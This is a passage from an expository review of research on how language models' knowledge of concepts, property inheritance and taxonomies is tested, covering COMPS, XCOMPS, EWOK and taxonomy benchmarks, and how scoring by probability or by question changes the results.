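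Misra and colleagues found that the left-to-right models tended to give the property to whichever creature the text had mentioned last. These models did better when the distractor came first. When it came between the right creature and the property, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, and GPT-J scored about 24%, 26.2 points below chance, even on pairs where it had been right about the real animals. The masked models also did worse with a distractor, but showed no consistent preference for the nearer creature, probably because they process text in both directions.

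Much larger models showed the same effect. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, a sample of 1,200 pairs from each version. With one creature, the largest model scored about 91%, as did three models that OpenAI had trained further on human demonstrations and, in two cases, also on code. With the distractor in between, every GPT-3 model scored below chance, and the extra training brought no clear improvement. These results are also dated, but they show that a researcher who had used only the single-wug items would have wrongly concluded that GPT-3 had nearly mastered inheritance.

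### Checks on the wording

"Wug" is not entirely new to a language model, because it comes from a famous 1958 study of how children learn word endings. Pictures usually show the wug as a kind of bird, so a model might be more likely to attribute flight to it than hooves. To check whether this affected the results, Misra and colleagues repeated the tests with random strings such as "kifosa" and "lepuvu". The general pattern stayed the same, and the models made the same choice as before on 80% of the pairs.

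But the choices matched 93% of the time with one creature and only 73% to 74% of the time with a distractor. Two sets of random choices would match 50% of the time, so with two creatures, a good part of the models' choices depended on arbitrary features of the names. This is another reason to think they had trouble keeping the names apart.

Changing "A wug is a robin" to "A wug is a type of robin" mattered less. The choices under the two wordings matched in 93% of the pairs with one creature and 88% of those with two. Adding "a type of" had made a big difference to the category BERT supplied for "daisy", but here the prompt supplies the category and the model only has to use it.

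Misra and colleagues did not test people on these items, and they acknowledge that people might also be vulnerable to distractors. A reader who can look back at the text would surely answer correctly, but someone who hears the sentences once, at normal speed, could easily forget which creature was the wug. The models therefore failed by the standard of correct inference, but without human results we can't tell how far, if at all, they fell short of people working under similar conditions.

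### Should models get instructions and examples?

People in psychology experiments get instructions and usually some practice, but the models in COMPS got neither. Andrew Lampinen, who has compared how people and models handle nested sentences, objected in 2022 to drawing conclusions from tests like this. A language model learns to imitate text by many writers with different purposes, and a short prompt does little to indicate which of them it should imitate. Misra and colleagues quote Lampinen's argument that models need to be "guided into an experiment-appropriate behavioral context".

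The wug items illustrate the problem. "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug" could be the start of a logic exercise, and "is not a dax" would be a sensible continuation. The prompt doesn't indicate that the next words should state a fact about robins. The comparison of probabilities still has a right answer, but the model may assign both continuations a very low probability.

Misra and colleagues accepted the criticism but warned that solved examples could also teach a model a shortcut. If every example introduces the right creature first, the model could learn to choose the first creature without taking robins or penguins into account, and it would get every similar test item right.

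Two of them returned to the question with a new co-author in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024). They gave models up to six solved examples, with and without instructions, and arranged the items so that relying on position would lead to a different answer from relying on meaning. In some sets of examples, the first creature always had the property, and in others the second always did. They then tested each model on items of both kinds.

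| Examples in the prompt | Test item | Result of following position | Result of following meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First creature always right | First creature right | correct | correct |
| First creature always right | Second creature right | wrong | correct |
| Second creature always right | Second creature right | correct | correct |
| Second creature always right | First creature right | wrong | correct |

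A model that only copies the position from the examples would score 100% on test items that match them and 0% on items that don't. A model that uses the meaning should score equally well on both. The gap between the two scores measures how much a model relies on position, which a single average would hide.

The animals, properties and invented words in the examples never appeared in the test items, so a model could not reuse an answer from the examples. The researchers used ten sets of examples, 256 test pairs and four versions of the instructions. In one version, aliens have come to Earth with their own words for animals, and the model's job is to teach them about the animals here. The published results use the version that worked best for each model, which favours the models somewhat.

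The eight base models ranged from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B (both 2024). Without examples, their accuracy averaged over the two positions was around chance, and instructions alone did not help. With examples, accuracy rose steadily to about the level the models reached on real animals. It mostly also rose on test items that didn't match the examples, although Llama 2 13B and OLMo 7B sometimes followed position without instructions.

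This supports Lampinen. Examples about other animals can't have taught a model that beavers have flat tails, so the models must already have known this and had some ability to apply it to the right creature. Their accuracy on real animals is also a sensible level to reach, because a model that transfers everything it believes about a real animal to an invented one will transfer its mistakes too. However, equal averages don't prove that a model was right about the same items, as the single-wug results showed.

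### "Which one of them has a flat tail?"

Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald then turned the same items into questions. They followed "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla" with "Which one of them has a flat tail?" and compared the probabilities of "wug" and "dax" as the answer.

The question version requires the same reasoning as the original, but a position rule is much easier to apply. In the original, the model scores the words "has a flat tail", which are the same whichever creature is right. In the question version, the answer is a creature's name, so the rule "choose the one mentioned first" gives an answer directly. The researchers therefore predicted that models would follow position more in the question version.

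The prediction held in about 11 of 16 cases, counting each base model once with instructions and once without, and in nine of those the effect seriously reduced accuracy. It was clearest in GPT-2 XL, OPT 6.7B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, which did much better when the test item matched the examples than when it didn't, with some scores on the mismatched items below chance. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B sometimes followed position too, but stayed above chance and close to their accuracy on real animals.

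A model that can infer that the wug has a flat tail should be able to name the wug when asked which creature has one. The failures are therefore good evidence that what many base models learned from the examples was tied to one form of the task. They are weaker evidence about what these models could do at their best, because the position rule fit every example in the prompt as well as the more sensible rule did. A person would probably notice that the answer was always the first creature, but could still use the question to find the answer. Mixing the order in the examples would have ruled out the position rule, and the models might then have done better.

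Four of the models also had instruction-tuned versions: OLMo 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. When given examples and instructions, the tuned models generally scored above chance on both versions of the task, and position affected them less than the base models. The instruction-tuned Gemma scored about the same however many examples it saw. It may have understood the task from the start, but the examples didn't help it correct its remaining errors.

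In the question version, the instruction-tuned OLMo preferred the first creature even after six examples in which the second was always right. It therefore had a fixed bias toward the first creature, the opposite of GPT-J's preference for the most recent one, and was not copying the examples. Both kinds of example were needed to show this, because if the first creature had been right in every example, the bias would have looked like learning from the prompt.

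Together, the two studies suggest that these models did not simply lack property inheritance. They could often transfer properties of beavers to a new creature, but the position of the creature's name in the text could override the transfer, sometimes after only a small change in the form of the question. Neither study settles whether the models transferred a property because the new creature belonged to the category or because it resembled the category's members.

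### Tracking names in newer models

Later research on models' internals helps explain why position has so much influence. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters recover which things in a text belong together. The models rely partly on position, which works well for items near the beginning or end and badly for those in the middle. They combine it with two other mechanisms that give a sharper signal. A text about one wug and one dax has almost no middle, so on this account models of that size should usually find the right creature. Errors could still occur when the signals conflict.

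COMPS now serves mostly as a test for very small models. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child encounters, used it in 2025 as a hidden task, released only two weeks before the deadline. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) compared models that scored about 53% or 54% on COMPS after training on 10 million words, and between 58% and 61% after 100 million. Larger models kept improving on COMPS after their grammar scores had levelled off, perhaps because COMPS depends more on memorised facts. Each COMPS score is a single average, so it doesn't separate knowledge of animals from the ability to keep track of a wug and a dax.

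Examples in the prompt are unlikely to help models this small. According to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, models trained on so little text don't develop a robust ability to learn from the prompt. Lampinen's objection is sound for models that can use examples, but for these models a test without examples is about the only kind available.

One experiment with such small models supports the view that the distractor items measure a separate ability. Language models normally start training with random vectors for their words. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, instead gave many words starting vectors computed from pictures of the things they name, then trained the models on about 10 million words of text alone. These models were more accurate than ordinary versions by 1.4 points on known concepts and 3.7 points on single wugs, but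 hardly at all on items with a distractor. The visual information evidently helped the models judge what a wug is like, but not which of two creatures was the wug. The gains are small, though, and models at this level may do so badly with distractors that better knowledge of concepts would not raise their scores.

The original form of COMPS needs probabilities that the leading commercial models no longer provide, but researchers could score those models' written answers to the question version. The closest recent test of such models is *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), which uses hierarchies built entirely from invented words such as "Kitylu" and "Atool". Each kind inherits the properties of the kinds above it unless the text states an exception. The model receives new facts one at a time, and after each one it answers yes, no or unknown to a question about a particular member of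 the hierarchy. The prompt contains all the necessary facts, so *DERELAB*, unlike COMPS, does not test whether a model can use what it learned in training about real animals.

Some of the facts concern a different branch of the hierarchy and should not affect the answer, just as the penguin should not affect the answer about the wug. Sadhu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after more than a third of these irrelevant facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the largest Gemma 4 model they tested did so after fewer than 1%. This suggests that irrelevant facts now rarely mislead good models, although it is not the same measure as accuracy on COMPS.

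Larger hierarchies still caused errors. On the two inheritance tasks, GPT-5.1 answered 93.0% and 96.6% of questions correctly in the easy versions, and 70.5% and 80.3% in the hard ones. Some errors came from keeping a conclusion after a new fact should have changed it. When GPT-5.1 had answered yes, it was 25 points less accurate after a fact that should have changed the answer to no than after a fact that supported the yes. For Qwen3-32B, the difference was 30 points when it answered immediately and about 7 when it reasoned at length first. Since the model was the same in both cases, the improvement must come from the reasoning and not from extra knowledge.

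## The same facts tested by probability and by question

COMPS tests models by comparing probabilities. When Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald turned its items into questions, some models did much worse. Hu and Levy had already studied this gap in 2023, mainly for grammar, and found that questions usually made models look less able. XCOMPS, by He and colleagues, then applied the comparison to concepts and properties in 17 languages. Some of the gap between the two methods reflects a real weakness in the models, and some comes from how researchers score answers.

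### Reading a probability or asking for it

When a prompt asks a model which word comes next, a researcher can read the correct answer from the model's own next-word probabilities. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model gives some probability to "are" and some to "is". If a prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, a model whose answers perfectly matched its predictions would give "are" and "is" the same probabilities as before.

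Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, all now obsolete. They measured probabilities directly and with three kinds of prompt: a short question, an instruction, and a longer question that put more text between the sentence and the answer. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the prompted and direct probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

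| Task | Test items | Correlation, over the three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 sentences about things like butterflies, 222 from news articles | 0.63 to 0.79 |
| Choose the likelier of two last words | 395 pairs, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Judge whether a sentence is good English | 735 grammar items | 0.20 |
| Choose the better of two sentences | the same 735 items | 0.22 to 0.24 |

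Direct measurement nearly always gave the best score, and the two methods agreed less as the task moved away from predicting a word. The drop in correlation from the first row to the second is partly due to how the correlations were calculated. In the first row, Hu and Levy correlated the log-probabilities of single words, and a rare word tends to be improbable under either method. In the other rows they correlated differences between a good option and a bad one, which removes much of that shared variation. The grammar rows are better evidence that the methods disagree. A correlation of 0.2 means that the direct measurements account for only about 4% of the variation in the prompted ones.

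Prompting is sometimes more accurate than measuring probability directly. In a small experiment in Mandarin, one GPT-3.5 model picked the better sentence about 60% of the time by direct probability and 80% with prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that OpenAI had optimised the model for English, so a bare Chinese sentence gave it too little context, while the prompts supplied more Chinese text. In tests of grammar in both English and Chinese, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after a question can also be more accurate than comparing the probabilities of bare sentences.

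### What a failed answer shows

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. A tired person can make a grammatical slip without having forgotten the rule. Hu and Levy suggest that if this distinction applies to language models, competence corresponds to the probabilities they assign to sentences, and performance to their answers when prompted. A model may then contain the relevant information but be unable to use it to answer a question about the sentence. They conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Solved examples, or room to reason before answering, can correct a model's errors, which fits this view.

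The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees, writing that models' "behavior directly reflects their competence". As Hu and Levy interpret the argument, a person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities from the same text no matter how long we wait. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2023 because newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-32B became much better at withdrawing outdated conclusions about invented kinds when it reasoned this way.

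A more practical objection is that knowledge a model can't state when asked is of little use to the person asking. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024), a test of basic concepts such as left and right, also treats failure under prompting as informative in its own right. It has the model match a short statement to the situation that makes it plausible. Suppose a piano stands in front of someone who then turns left. The piano is now on that person's right, whereas after a right turn it would be on the left. The probability method scores one statement after both versions of the situation:

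$$\Delta=\log p(\text{piano on the right}\mid\text{turned left})-\log p(\text{piano on the right}\mid\text{turned right})$$

As in COMPS, an answer is correct if Δ is above zero. A model that tends to repeat the word "right" gets the item wrong. Of the two prompting methods, one instead asks the model to choose between the situations, and the other asks it to rate how plausible each combination is from 1 to 5.

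On the items about social relations, scores depended heavily on the method. MPT-30B, an open model from 2023, scored 82% when tested by probability, 49% when asked to choose and 51% when asked to give ratings. Guessing would score 50%. The chat version of the same model scored 83%, 51% and 64%. People's choices and ratings almost always agreed (0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), while agreement for the models ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. The smaller MPT-7B had the highest agreement of the models but scored only 49% and 50% on the two prompted tasks, so its consistency did not show that it knew the facts.

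Someone who asked MPT-30B about social relations would have learned almost nothing, so the prompted score is the right one to report for people who want answers from the model. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude from that score that the model had learned nothing about social relations. Most of the dispute is resolved once testers say whether a score is meant to show what the model can answer or what it has learned.

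Probability scores can also reflect more than knowledge. When direct measurement gives a higher score than questioning, the model may have knowledge that the question didn't elicit, or the score may reflect a word association, such as the one between archers and arrows.

### One fact in three forms

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, added a third method, which trains a classifier on the model's internal vectors. They used COMPS for concepts and other sets of minimal pairs for grammar, in English, Chinese and German. One of the English concept items looks like this:

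| Method | What the model receives | Correct when |
|---|---|---|
| Question | a request to say which word, "helmet" or "cap", comes next, followed by "What can absorb shocks?" | "helmet" is more probable than "cap" |
| Direct probability | "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks", separately | the first sentence is more probable |
| Internal vectors | the same two sentences | the classifier labels the first acceptable and the second unacceptable |

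The classifier takes the vector for the last token of each sentence, since that vector can carry information from all the earlier tokens. To check how much the classifier could achieve without any help from the model, He and colleagues also trained it on random vectors, one for each distinct sentence. They then adjusted the score. If $F$ is the F-score on the real vectors and $R$ the F-score on the random ones, the adjusted score is

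$$F\left(1+\frac{0.5-R}{0.5}\right)=2F(1-R)$$

A classifier that scores 0.80 on real vectors and 0.60 on random ones therefore gets an adjusted score of 0.64. This is a reasonable penalty for memorising sentences, but the formula is somewhat arbitrary. For example, it can give a score above 1 when $F$ is high and $R$ is slightly below 0.5.

The classifier scored highest, direct probability came second and questions came last. On sentence structure, the classifier averaged 97% and the questions 56.1%. He et al. take this as evidence that the models' competence exceeds their performance, and describe the classifier as a reliable ground truth for competence.

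That goes too far, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled sentences, while the model had to answer the question without any examples. The experiments on erasing information from BERT also showed that a classifier can find information the model doesn't use. The question about the helmet asks for the next word of a sentence but then supplies a complete question, which might confuse a person too. A better prompt could have narrowed the gap, and He and colleagues acknowledge that poor prompts can hide what a model knows.

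### Concepts in 17 languages

XCOMPS uses the same three methods on translated COMPS items. One true sentence is "A toaster is used for heating food." The false versions replace the toaster with a coffee maker, a refrigerator, a kettle or, for the random comparison, a wren. Language experts translated the concepts and properties into German and Chinese by hand, which settled many ambiguities, since words such as the German one for a sports bat can't also refer to the animal. GPT-4o then translated them into the other 15 languages, human experts corrected its translations, and GPT-4o assembled the sentences.

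Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did relatively well in English and clearly worse in languages with less training text, with Hungarian and Catalan among the largest drops. The direct probabilities and the classifier scores correlated strongly for every kind of wrong concept, and He and colleagues conclude that direct measurement closely tracks what the model represents internally. In 2024 they had found that direct measurement did worse than the classifier, but mainly for grammar. So for concepts, these two methods seem to agree with each other more than either agrees with the model's answers to questions.

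The correlation across languages doesn't show that the two methods succeed on the same items. A model trained on little Hungarian text will probably do badly in Hungarian by any method, and differences like this alone would make the scores correlate.

The direct score also has a flaw that the original COMPS avoided. COMPS scores only the property phrase, but He and colleagues compare whole sentences, and the log-probability of a sentence includes the concept's name:

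$$\log p(\text{sentence})=\log p(\text{name})+\log p(\text{property}\mid\text{name})$$

In an invented example, the name "toaster" scores −12 and the more common "kettle" scores −10, while the property scores −6 after "toaster" and −7.5 after "kettle". The model associates heating food more strongly with toasters, but the false sentence about kettles has the higher total, −17.5 compared with −18. Subtracting the name's score would fix this. Otherwise, some of the variation between languages may come from how common the names are and how many tokens they take up.

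The wording of the sentences may also make the probabilities less reliable. The Spanish version begins "Tostadora se utiliza", without the article that Spanish normally requires. Both sentences in a pair have this fault, so it doesn't favour either one. Hu and Levy's Mandarin result is another reason for caution about bare sentences in languages other than English.

He and colleagues also report lower scores for languages with more complex word forms. They compare two languages whose words hardly change form (Chinese and Vietnamese), eleven whose words change moderately, and four whose words are chains of parts (Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish). With so few languages in the first and last groups, differences in the amount of training text could easily produce the same pattern.

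The first version of XCOMPS also compared three forms of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and one trained on text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. According to He and colleagues, instruction tuning improved performance on concepts but not the classifier's scores. In languages with little training text, training on DeepSeek-R1's text improved the classifier's scores but hardly improved the model's answers. The published version tests only the instruction-tuned model.

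The 2024 study compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. As in the other study, instruction tuning made little difference to the classifier's scores. It helped the models answer questions about grammar, but their answers about concepts were about as good as before. The results of the two studies therefore differ on whether instruction tuning helps a model answer questions about concepts. The studies used different models and languages, and either could be the reason.

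### How the format changes the score

A tester chooses whether to give the model a statement or a question and, separately, whether to read its reply as probabilities or as written text. Hu and Levy, like He and colleagues, varied only the first choice. Even when they used questions, they compared the probabilities of two fixed replies, such as "helmet" and "cap". When a model scores badly on such a question, its judgement may be wrong, or the scoring may have failed to capture its judgement.

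One way to miss it is through competition between synonyms. Suppose a model has to name a seat for three people, and it gives "sofa" a probability of 0.20, "couch" 0.20, "settee" 0.10 and "bench" 0.25. The concept SOFA has twice the probability of BENCH, but a comparison of "sofa" with "bench" goes to the bench. A common correction is to subtract the score that each word would get after some neutral text:

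$$\text{score}(a)=\log p(a\mid\text{question})-\log p(a\mid\text{neutral text})$$

If "sofa" has a probability of 0.01 after "The answer is" and "bench" has 0.02, the question makes "sofa" 20 times as probable and "bench" 12.5 times, so "sofa" scores higher. But the correction doesn't add the probabilities of synonyms together, and the result depends on which neutral text the tester picks. It can also overrate rare words. A word that rises from 0.0001 to 0.003 becomes 30 times as probable and would score higher than both, although the model would almost never say it.

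Listing the options in the prompt reduces the competition, because the model has only to repeat one of them. It also lets the order of the options influence the answer. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* includes models that answered "1" whatever the item was. To see how such a habit can hide a correct judgement, let $e$ be the strength of a model's preference for the right option and $b$ its preference for the label "1" over "2", both in log-probability. The difference between the two labels is then

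$$d_1=b+e\ \text{ with the right option first},\qquad d_2=b-e\ \text{ with it second}$$

With $e=1$ and $b=3$, both differences are positive, so the model always answers "1" and scores 50%. Hu and Levy presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which stops a fixed preference from raising the score but still leaves this model at chance. Computing $(d_1-d_2)/2$ gives $e$, whose positive sign indicates the correct judgement.

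This is exact only if the model's preference for a label is the same in every question. It also requires probabilities, so for most closed models testers can only rotate the options and see whether the choice changes. Four options have 24 possible orders. Rotating through four of those orders puts every option in every position once, but it doesn't vary which options are next to each other.

A bias towards "yes" has a similar effect. A model that says yes to 95% of true statements and 60% of false ones scores 84% on a test where 80% of the statements are true. Hu and Levy instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad sentences, which would be 67.5% for this model. This removes the advantage of saying yes too often, but it doesn't show whether the model could tell true from false without the bias. To find out, a tester can check whether "Yes" is more probable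 after a true statement than after a false one.

In Hu and Levy's experiments, every model that did better than chance was more accurate when it saw both sentences than when it judged each alone. Part of the improvement may come from removing the bias towards one reply. But seeing both sentences also shows the model exactly what it has to judge, so the size of the improvement doesn't measure the bias.

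### Flaw or artifact?

The layout of a multiple-choice question can matter even more. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 templates, which GPT-4o wrote by rephrasing the original prompts. The templates differed in their instructions, in how they asked for the answer, and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Switching from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

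These scores came from the probabilities of the answer options. Hua and colleagues then let the models write their answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each one with the correct answer. Gemma's average was now 90%. The standard deviation across templates, a measure of how much the scores vary, fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. (They also give a range of 17 points for the new scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

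Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so on the worst template the probabilities revealed almost nothing about what Gemma could answer. The most likely cause is a mismatch at the first token. The scoring method compares the probabilities of, say, "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer should begin. A chat model may give nearly all its probability there to "The", because it is about to write "The correct answer is B". The four letters then share a tiny remainder, and their ranking can have little to do with the answer that follows. Hua and colleagues do not separate this mismatch from other effects of the template, so the 65-point range is an upper limit on the mismatch's effect.

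Their finding seems to contradict Hu and Levy, who trusted probabilities over answers, but Hu and Levy's best method was to score the statement itself, without asking a question. Hua and colleagues' weak method was to ask a question and then score fixed replies. Hu and Levy's prompts and the XCOMPS questions were scored the same way, so some of the poor results for questions in those studies may come from the scoring. Nobody seems to have checked this by reading full written answers to the XCOMPS items, which would be easy with an instruction-tuned model.

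Rigid scoring also causes trouble with written answers. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the usual method counts the words an answer shares with the expected one, so it penalises synonyms. Hua and colleagues correlated the model rankings from each pair of templates. The average correlation was 0.59 with word counting and 0.87 when a second language model judged the answers. On a mathematics test, where the scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions, the program and the judge both gave 0.96. Recognising equivalent answers makes the rankings more consistent, and it doesn't always require a second language model.

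Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. This is convincing for average scores, but some of their results show that individual answers still depend on wording. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of the six tests, under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The figure was 14% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma's average was so stable, and 48% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

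Such changes can cancel out, so that a model gets a different set of questions right each time but always about the same number. That is good enough for comparing models, but not for claiming that a model knows a particular fact, which is what a test of concepts usually aims to show. Ravichander and colleagues asked BERT about robins in both the singular and the plural for this reason, and their check is still needed when a judge reads full answers. The high rate on GPQA suggests that wording matters most when a model is unsure or guessing.

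The judge that reads the whole answer can make mistakes, although replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed the average scores on ARC-Challenge by less than one point. A model that writes freely may also reason before it answers, so its score can reflect what it can work out as well as what it can recall. This may be why average accuracy tended to rise along with stability.

Newer models' scores vary little on easy questions. GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025, averaged 96% on ARC-Challenge with a standard deviation of half a point, but a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. In 2026, scores can still vary widely on harder tasks with rigid answer formats. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka's test with dictionary definitions when it was given solved examples.

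## Asking chat models about whole taxonomies

Most of the tests so far used familiar concepts, such as robins, toasters and helmets. Working taxonomies contain concepts that are much more obscure. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) keeps a taxonomy of living things with about 2.2 million entries, and hardly anyone writes about most of them. In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) tested 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, on this taxonomy and nine others. All 18 models are now out of date.

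The taxonomies range from the product categories of eBay, Amazon and Google to Glottolog, which classifies the world's languages and dialects. Sun and colleagues ranked them from common to specialised by searching Google for 100 names from each and averaging the number of results.

### Why the wrong parent matters

The researchers turned links in each taxonomy into questions such as "Is Sinitic language a type of Sino-Tibetan language?", which the model could answer with yes, no or "I don't know". Half the questions named the true parent (the category directly above), and half named a wrong one. In the easy version, the wrong parent was a random category from the same level as the true one. In the hard version, it was an "uncle", a sibling of the true parent. If SPANIEL falls under DOG, for example, "Is a spaniel a type of fern?" would be easy and "Is a spaniel a type of cat?" would be hard.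 A multiple-choice version offered the true parent and three uncles.

The table gives GPT-4's results on seven of the taxonomies.

| Taxonomy | Easy | Hard | "I don't know" on hard | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google products | 96.2% | 85.7% | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| Schema.org (general web vocabulary) | 77.3% | 73.4% | 19.3% | 90.7% |
| ICD-10-CM (medical diagnoses) | 96.4% | 91.7% | 0.1% | 96.4% |
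| Computer science topics | 86.0% | 70.8% | 1.7% | 79.0% |
| GeoNames (geographical features) | 64.8% | 65.2% | 0.2% | 69.5% |
| Glottolog (languages) | 71.0% | 62.6% | 15.4% | 68.3% |
| NCBI (living things) | 78.9% | 65.3% | 13.2% | 70.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | – | 25% |

Both yes/no versions contain the same questions about true parents, so the difference in scores comes from the questions about wrong parents. On living things, GPT-4 scored 13.6 points lower overall in the hard version, which means it was about 27 points worse at rejecting uncles than at rejecting random categories. As in COMPS, rejecting a distant alternative takes much less knowledge than rejecting a similar one. GeoNames has no such gap because it has only two levels. Its parents are the nine top categories, so uncles and random wrong parents are drawn from the same set.

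A hard wrong parent is also more likely to be defensible. A shop could reasonably list the same product in two neighbouring departments, but a model that accepted the second one would lose a point.

Models generally did worse on the specialised taxonomies, with some exceptions. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and other models did well on medical diagnoses because the diagnostic codes appear in a lot of ordinary text, such as text about insurance billing.

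### Counting "I don't know"

Sun and colleagues define accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and they report the share of "I don't know" replies separately. A cautious model can therefore score below 50% while making few mistakes. On the hard Schema.org questions, Claude 3 Opus scored only 31.5%, but it said "I don't know" to 66.3% and was wrong on just 2.2%. If $A$ is the accuracy and $M$ the share of "I don't know" replies, the accuracy on the questions a model did answer is

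$$\frac{A}{1-M}=\frac{0.315}{1-0.663}\approx 0.93$$

The same formula gives 91% for GPT-4. Google's Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters never answered "I don't know" and scored 78.6%, which is higher than the plain accuracy of the other two models but lower than their adjusted figures. The adjusted figure can overstate the accuracy of cautious models, because they may have answered only the easiest questions.

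The multiple-choice version helps show whether a model that often answered "I don't know" lacked the knowledge. Claude 3 Opus said "I don't know" to only 2.0% of the Schema.org questions in that format and got 89.4% right, so it had declined to confirm many links it could pick out from a list. Llama 2 7B had said "I don't know" to every hard Schema.org question. Given options, it nearly always chose one but was right only 30.4% of the time, not much better than guessing, so it seems to have lacked the knowledge.

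Multiple-choice questions could also understate what a model knows. Vicuna-33B, a chat model built on Llama, scored 72.8% on the hard yes/no questions about Schema.org but 26.6% on the multiple-choice ones. Replacing "a type of" with "a kind of" or "a sort of" had little effect.

### Deeper levels and revealing names

In most of the taxonomies, accuracy fell as the categories became more specific. GPT-4 correctly placed Sinitic under Sino-Tibetan, but it made mistakes further down the same chain, where Hailu is a dialect of Hakka Chinese.

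The NCBI taxonomy of living things was an exception. Most models did only slightly better than guessing at its middle levels, then improved suddenly at the last step, from species to genus. Sun and colleagues give a likely reason, which is that a species' name includes its genus. *Verbascum chaixii* belongs to *Verbascum*, so a model can get the link right by matching the words. Peng and colleagues had left items whose names overlap like this out of COPEN, and BERT's score there suggests how much difference they can make.

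Training a 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 on links from these kinds of taxonomy raised its average score on the hard questions from 73% to 82%. Sun and colleagues recommend that people keep building specialised taxonomies by hand but let models replace the lower levels of common ones. In a trial, they replaced the lowest level of Amazon's taxonomy, which held 59% of its entries, with Llama 2 70B. The model found 79% of the products that belonged in a category, but 29% of the products it returned did not belong there, and these results are probably not good enough for a shop.

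### Is a cat an animal, a vehicle or a fruit?

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, used a stricter yes/no rule. A model has to say yes to "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" and no to four versions with a wrong category, such as VEHICLE, FRUIT, TOOL or VEGETABLE. One mistake fails the whole item. Suppose a model guesses, saying yes with probability $q$ each time. It passes an item with probability

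$$q(1-q)^4$$

A coin flip, with $q=1/2$, passes 1 item in 32, or 3.1%. The best guessing strategy is to say yes one time in five, which passes 8.2% of items. A model that always says yes, or always says no, passes none, so the rule guards against the yes-bias that inflates ordinary yes/no scores.

Qin and colleagues tested seven pairs of open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each pair has a text-only model and a version of it trained further on images and text together. On 276 items of this kind, most pairs did well, and the two models in a pair scored about the same. The wrong categories in the cat example are as remote as those in Sun and colleagues' easy version, so a high score doesn't show that a model can make fine distinctions.

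The researchers also tested the same taxonomic links inside another task. The model was given a text description of a scene, such as one with a dog on a yellow surfboard, and had to answer questions about it. In some questions, they replaced "dog" with a more general word from the chain DOG → CANINE → MAMMAL → VERTEBRATE → ANIMAL, as in "are there any mammals?" Each question again had four versions with wrong categories. The vision-trained model beat its text-only partner in six of the seven pairs, even though the task included no pictures.

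Practice on similar questions could explain this advantage, because some of the models had trained on GQA, the public set of questions about photographs that the scenes come from. However, the advantage was clearest in Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, whose developers had not used GQA. Without the descriptions, the vision-trained models got only 49% to 60% of the original questions right, so they had not simply memorised the answers. They may still have benefited from general practice at answering questions about scenes.

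A more serious problem with the scores is that, by the paper's counts, the correct answer to all five questions is no in about 40% of the items. If the dog is brown, the model should answer no to "Do you see mammals that are white?" and to the same question about fruits. A model that always answered no would pass all of these items. It would also score 100% on one of the paper's measures, which counts only cases where the model was right about the original word. A model that failed to classify dogs as mammals would also pass, because it would identify no mammals in the scene. Some of the vision-trained models' advantage could therefore come from a stronger tendency to answer no.

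### Why knowing and using come apart

Qin and colleagues considered whether the advantage arises because training on images changes what a model knows about categories or because it helps the model use what it already knows. The similar scores on direct questions support the second explanation, as do the models' internal word vectors, whose pattern of similarities was almost identical within each pair (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99).

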